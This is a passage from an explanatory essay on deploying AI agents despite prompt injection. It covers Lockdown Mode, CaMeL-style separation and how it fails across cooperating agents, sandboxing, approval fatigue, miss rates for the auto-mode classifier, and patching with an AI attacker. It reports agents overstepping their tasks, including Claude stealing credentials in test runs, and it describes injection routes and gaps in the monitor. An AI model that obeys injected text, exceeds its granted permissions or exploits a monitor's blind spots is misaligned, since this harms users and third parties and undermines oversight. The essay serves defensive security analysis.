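The protection still has gaps. Check Point's route through web page previews worked until September, and OpenAI warns that data could leak through apps the user has enabled or through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". One possible combination involves memory, which Lockdown Mode leaves on. A personal user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so an instruction planted in memory during a locked chat could, in principle, take effect in an unlocked one. Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In employer-managed workspaces, it does not switch off every app, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe.

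The setting removes many of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the setting was not meant for everyone, but that the added protection was worth the lost features for people at higher risk because of who they are or the data they handle.

### Separating instructions from data

A lab can also keep the tools but prevent untrusted text from reaching the model that controls them. Willison proposed such a design in 2023. It uses a privileged model, which plans the work and never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. *CaMeLoT (2026)* describes its parts, which would handle a request to send Julie a summary of all job applicants as follows:

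1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the records, summarise them, send the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter gives the records to the quarantined model and stores the summary it returns, labelled with where the data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter can check those labels against security rules, such as a ban on emailing private data to outsiders.

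Suppose one applicant's record contains an instruction to email everything to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but can only return text. The program was complete before the records were opened, and it has no step that sends such an email.

This design gives up some usefulness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* points out that it cannot handle tasks whose steps appear only in the untrusted data, such as following a setup guide from a website. An attacker can also still corrupt the summary, for example by making one applicant look better than the others, and Julie will receive it unless a security rule forbids it. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* adds that systems which track the flow of information often loosen their guarantees to stay usable, and advises reviewers to examine exactly where they do so.

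The guarantee also fails when protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave the request about the applicants to a coordinating agent that could call a database agent and a messaging agent, all three using CaMeL. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated it as data, but the coordinator then put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its message to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

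Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by passing untrusted data between agents through a separate channel. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and 0.0 per cent with the repair. They set no security rules of the kind in step 4, so these rates do not measure protection against corrupted data. The repair made the agents less useful, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. If that trend continues, separation will become easier to justify for products that now rely on the model's resistance to attacks.

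### Containing the system

Containment means assuming that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing, and limiting what it can reach when it does. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. Anthropic found that the sandbox also made the product less annoying, because Claude no longer had to ask before actions that the sandbox had made safe. Permission requests fell by 84 per cent.

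Containment can prevent harm that a better model might not, as the exercise with the stolen credentials shows. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs, and Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same. It concludes that only restrictions in the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the upload or by keeping the credentials out of reach. These restrictions work equally well against an attacker, a careless user and an overeager model.

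Isolation takes work to maintain, because each new ability needs its own configuration and many useful tasks need the network. It can also make a product less reliable. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user had no agent to help fix it. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent executes still runs there. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some of them need other programs on the user's computer. Companies complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but this is not live monitoring.

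A weakness in any part of the boundary can defeat it. Anthropic reports that well-tested components such as the virtual machine software held up, while the leak of Cowork's files went through a proxy the company had written itself. To limit damage inside the boundary, Cowork users can make a folder read-only, or allow Claude to edit files but not delete them.

### Asking for approval

Where containment would block the task, the agent can ask the user for permission first. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The study of paid testers is better evidence, because every tester saw one clearly dangerous command. They refused it about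 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

People look more carefully at some questions than at others. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. A lab may therefore get more protection from asking users a few questions about the agent's plans than from asking hundreds about single commands.

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It does not receive web pages or files either, which keeps most injected text away from it. A quick filter checks each action first, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter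 flags.

How many dangerous actions get through depends on the test:

| Dangerous actions tested | Share the check missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its task | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after Anthropic improved the check | 7% |
| Outside test with ambiguous permissions | 81% |

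The 17 per cent figure is the most realistic of these, but it is only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but counted something that only resembled permission as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

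The last row comes from a test designed to target this weakness. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account, describes sessions in which the agent had permission to touch one thing but not a very similar thing next to it. Some of the missed actions were of a type that never goes to the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions that were sent to it. The test shows where the check fails, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in normal use.

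The check wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Anthropic considers a 17 per cent miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who read each request carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the requests switched off. The company made auto mode the default on several plans in August but still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

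### Releasing in stages

A staged release can limit the number of users, as Anthropic did with Claude in Chrome, or limit what all users can do, as it did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The block frustrated people with ordinary medical questions, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests, though professional work in areas such as virology stayed blocked.

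If a lab starts with too broad a restriction, its early mistakes mostly inconvenience people, whereas with a narrow one it would learn about the gaps from those who exploited them.

A small pilot reveals less about rare harms. If a feature seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month, a month-long pilot with 1,000 users has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no such harm. Attackers also have little reason to target such a small group. A pilot is more useful for finding common mistakes and for giving outside researchers time to look for rare ones.

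### Patching attacks as they appear

OpenAI has used continuous patching to protect the agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The company used reinforcement learning to train an AI attacker to write prompt injections. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator and receive a full record of how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. It then revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders cannot see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should have an advantage over real attackers.

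When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and improves the monitoring and instructions around the model. After one such round, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. The attacker had found ways to get the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, including methods that human testers had missed.

The announcement gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so the update's benefit is hard to judge. Patching makes known attacks less useful and forces attackers to use more resources. But even when a lab patches quickly, users are exposed to each new attack until the lab finds it. Patching is therefore useful alongside a barrier outside the model but shouldn't replace one.

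### Warning users

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including internet access for Codex. OpenAI says that users should be able to decide whether to accept such risks, and that it will remove a label once its safeguards have improved enough. The Codex label appears beside settings that control which sites the agent may contact, so a developer who reads it can immediately do something about the risk.

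The advice to Atlas users is harder to follow. OpenAI recommends staying logged out of websites when possible, checking each confirmation, and avoiding broad requests such as telling the agent to review all email and do whatever is needed. These steps reduce risk, but users who follow them give up much of the convenience of having an agent. Users also can't check a web page for text that is hidden from them. Warnings don't protect third parties either, such as the owner of an account that an agent gives away.

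### The case for shipping

The strongest reason to ship is that the feature is useful. Anthropic argues that not deploying agents means forgoing more benefits as they take on work that once needed a person or a team, and that this strongly favours adoption as long as products can be made safe. It reports, for instance, that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found would also have stayed hidden for longer if Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself.

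Using a feature also produces evidence that laboratory testing cannot. Anthropic could build its collection of 52 overeager actions only because Claude had attempted them in real sessions. Outside researchers found the leaks in ChatGPT's memory and Claude's sandbox after the products launched.

These arguments support some form of release, but seldom the riskiest form. A lab that considers only whether to launch a feature as designed won't compare it with safer versions. In the earlier worked example, adding memory to an assistant with email access raised the expected loss by $8,000 a month. Suppose users would value the memory feature at $6,000 a month. Shipping it as designed would do more harm than good. A version that saves only what users type into a memory settings page might be worth $4,000 a month to them, but it would avoid almost all of the added loss, so it would be worth shipping.

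The sum also doesn't show that the company collects the subscription fee while the user loses the private messages. A lab that bears little of the loss will tend to consider more launches worthwhile than its users would.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase *normalization of deviance* to describe how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger. There was evidence that cold weather worsened damage to a part, but managers kept finding reasons to continue flying because earlier flights had survived.

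In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Johann Rehberger argues that the same process is happening in AI: companies let unreliable model output trigger important actions, see that nothing bad happens, and conclude that the system is secure. No single decision looks reckless. Teams take a temporary shortcut, the product keeps working, and eventually nobody remembers why the restriction existed. Competition makes this worse because it rewards speed. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused large and visible economic harm.

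Some published figures fit this account. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. OpenAI relaxed the memory and supervision restrictions on its browser agent without publishing comparable attack tests.

A company can also relax a rule because it has learned something, as Anthropic did when it used attack tests to justify requiring fewer approvals in its browser extension. Rehberger's argument applies most strongly when the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check whether the reason for the restriction still holds, which is only possible if the company recorded the reason.

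### Who is responsible for an expected flaw?

OpenAI classified planted memories as a "Model Safety Issue", and Anthropic at first closed the report about Claude's file leak as out of scope. Both decisions rest on the idea that a model's tendency to obey injected text is expected behaviour and not a vulnerability.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues, from an offensive security perspective, that a successful injection reflects a design choice, because vendors decide how much power to give an agent and more power means more risk. Blocking one prompt and calling the problem fixed gives users a false sense of security, because another prompt will work, often on the same day. The essay compares injections to malware, which researchers share openly instead of reporting each new sample to Microsoft or Apple. It would reserve private reports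 for faults in an agent's architecture.

But if injection follows from a design choice, the vendor is responsible for that choice. Rehberger particularly objects to vendors who make insecure choices for their users by default. He thinks developers should treat a model's output as untrusted and put access checks and other controls after it. The two positions are compatible, because a lab can accept that its model will sometimes follow injected instructions and still treat every way this could cause serious harm as a bug it has to fix.

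Choosing the default is hard. Willison inferred from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ordinary ChatGPT lacks robust protection against determined data theft. OpenAI can reply that most people are unlikely targets and would lose a lot if it switched off live browsing for everyone. That is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes, but less convincing for a small medical practice that has connected its files and has never heard of prompt injection, because the people who most need the setting may not know it exists. A lab could reduce this problem by offering the stricter mode when a user connects sensitive data.

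### A record for one tolerated flaw

A lab that ships a model with a known flaw should write down why it considered this acceptable, so that someone reconsiders the decision when the next feature is added. The record below is an invented example for a hypothetical assistant that reads web pages and edits files in one folder. Only the attack rates are real; they are the published figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

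| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The model sometimes follows instructions hidden in pages and files |
| Measured rate | About 0.1% of single attempts succeed, and 5–6% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts |
| Limits of the measurement | Testers chose attacks developed against other models, and did not test this product |
| Worst accepted harm | Loss of one day's edits in one folder, or a misleading summary |
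| Assumption 1 | Nothing the model does can send data out. Test: plant a made-up secret and search the logs of an outside server |
| Assumption 2 | Nothing from one session reaches the next. Test: inspect the full model input of a new session |
| Assumption 3 | The user can restore every file. Test: delete the folder and recover it from the daily backup |
| Safeguards counted | Sandbox without network access for the model's code, and page fetching limited to stored copies |
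| Safeguards not counted | User approval, because people approve almost everything |
| Owner | The product's head of engineering, who can switch the feature off |
| Expiry date | 5 March 2027, or the release of a new model if that comes first |
| If nobody renews it | The assistant loses web access until someone repeats the tests |
| Features that reopen it | Memory, connectors, any new permitted site, live browsing, other agents, scheduled tasks |
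| Other events that reopen it | Removal of a safeguard, a new group of users, a stronger test attacker, a report from outside |

The assumptions matter more than the rate because the product is acceptable only if a successful attack can do little. Each assumption states one reason why that is so, in a way a tester can disprove. If OpenAI had kept such a record for ChatGPT's image leak in 2023, it would probably have included the assumption that a leak ends with the conversation, which would have become false the day ChatGPT's memory feature launched.

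The expiry date guards against slow drift, including changes that nobody proposes as a feature, but only if renewal requires new tests. Otherwise the owner can sign the same record every three months without checking it again, which is an example of what Rehberger describes.

Suppose a team now wants to add an email connector that can read and send messages. Assumption 1 fails, because email is a way to send data out. An attacker who plants text on a web page may get only one chance with a particular user, but anyone can send that user 100 emails. The relevant rate could therefore rise from the measured one in 1,000 to about one in 18, even though the model is the same. The worst accepted harm would also grow from a day's edits to the contents of the mailbox.

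The owner could refuse the connector, or offer one that reads only messages from the user's existing contacts and cannot send any. An attacker who takes over a contact's account could still target the user through that version, so the new record would have to state this risk, add a test for it and set a new expiry date.
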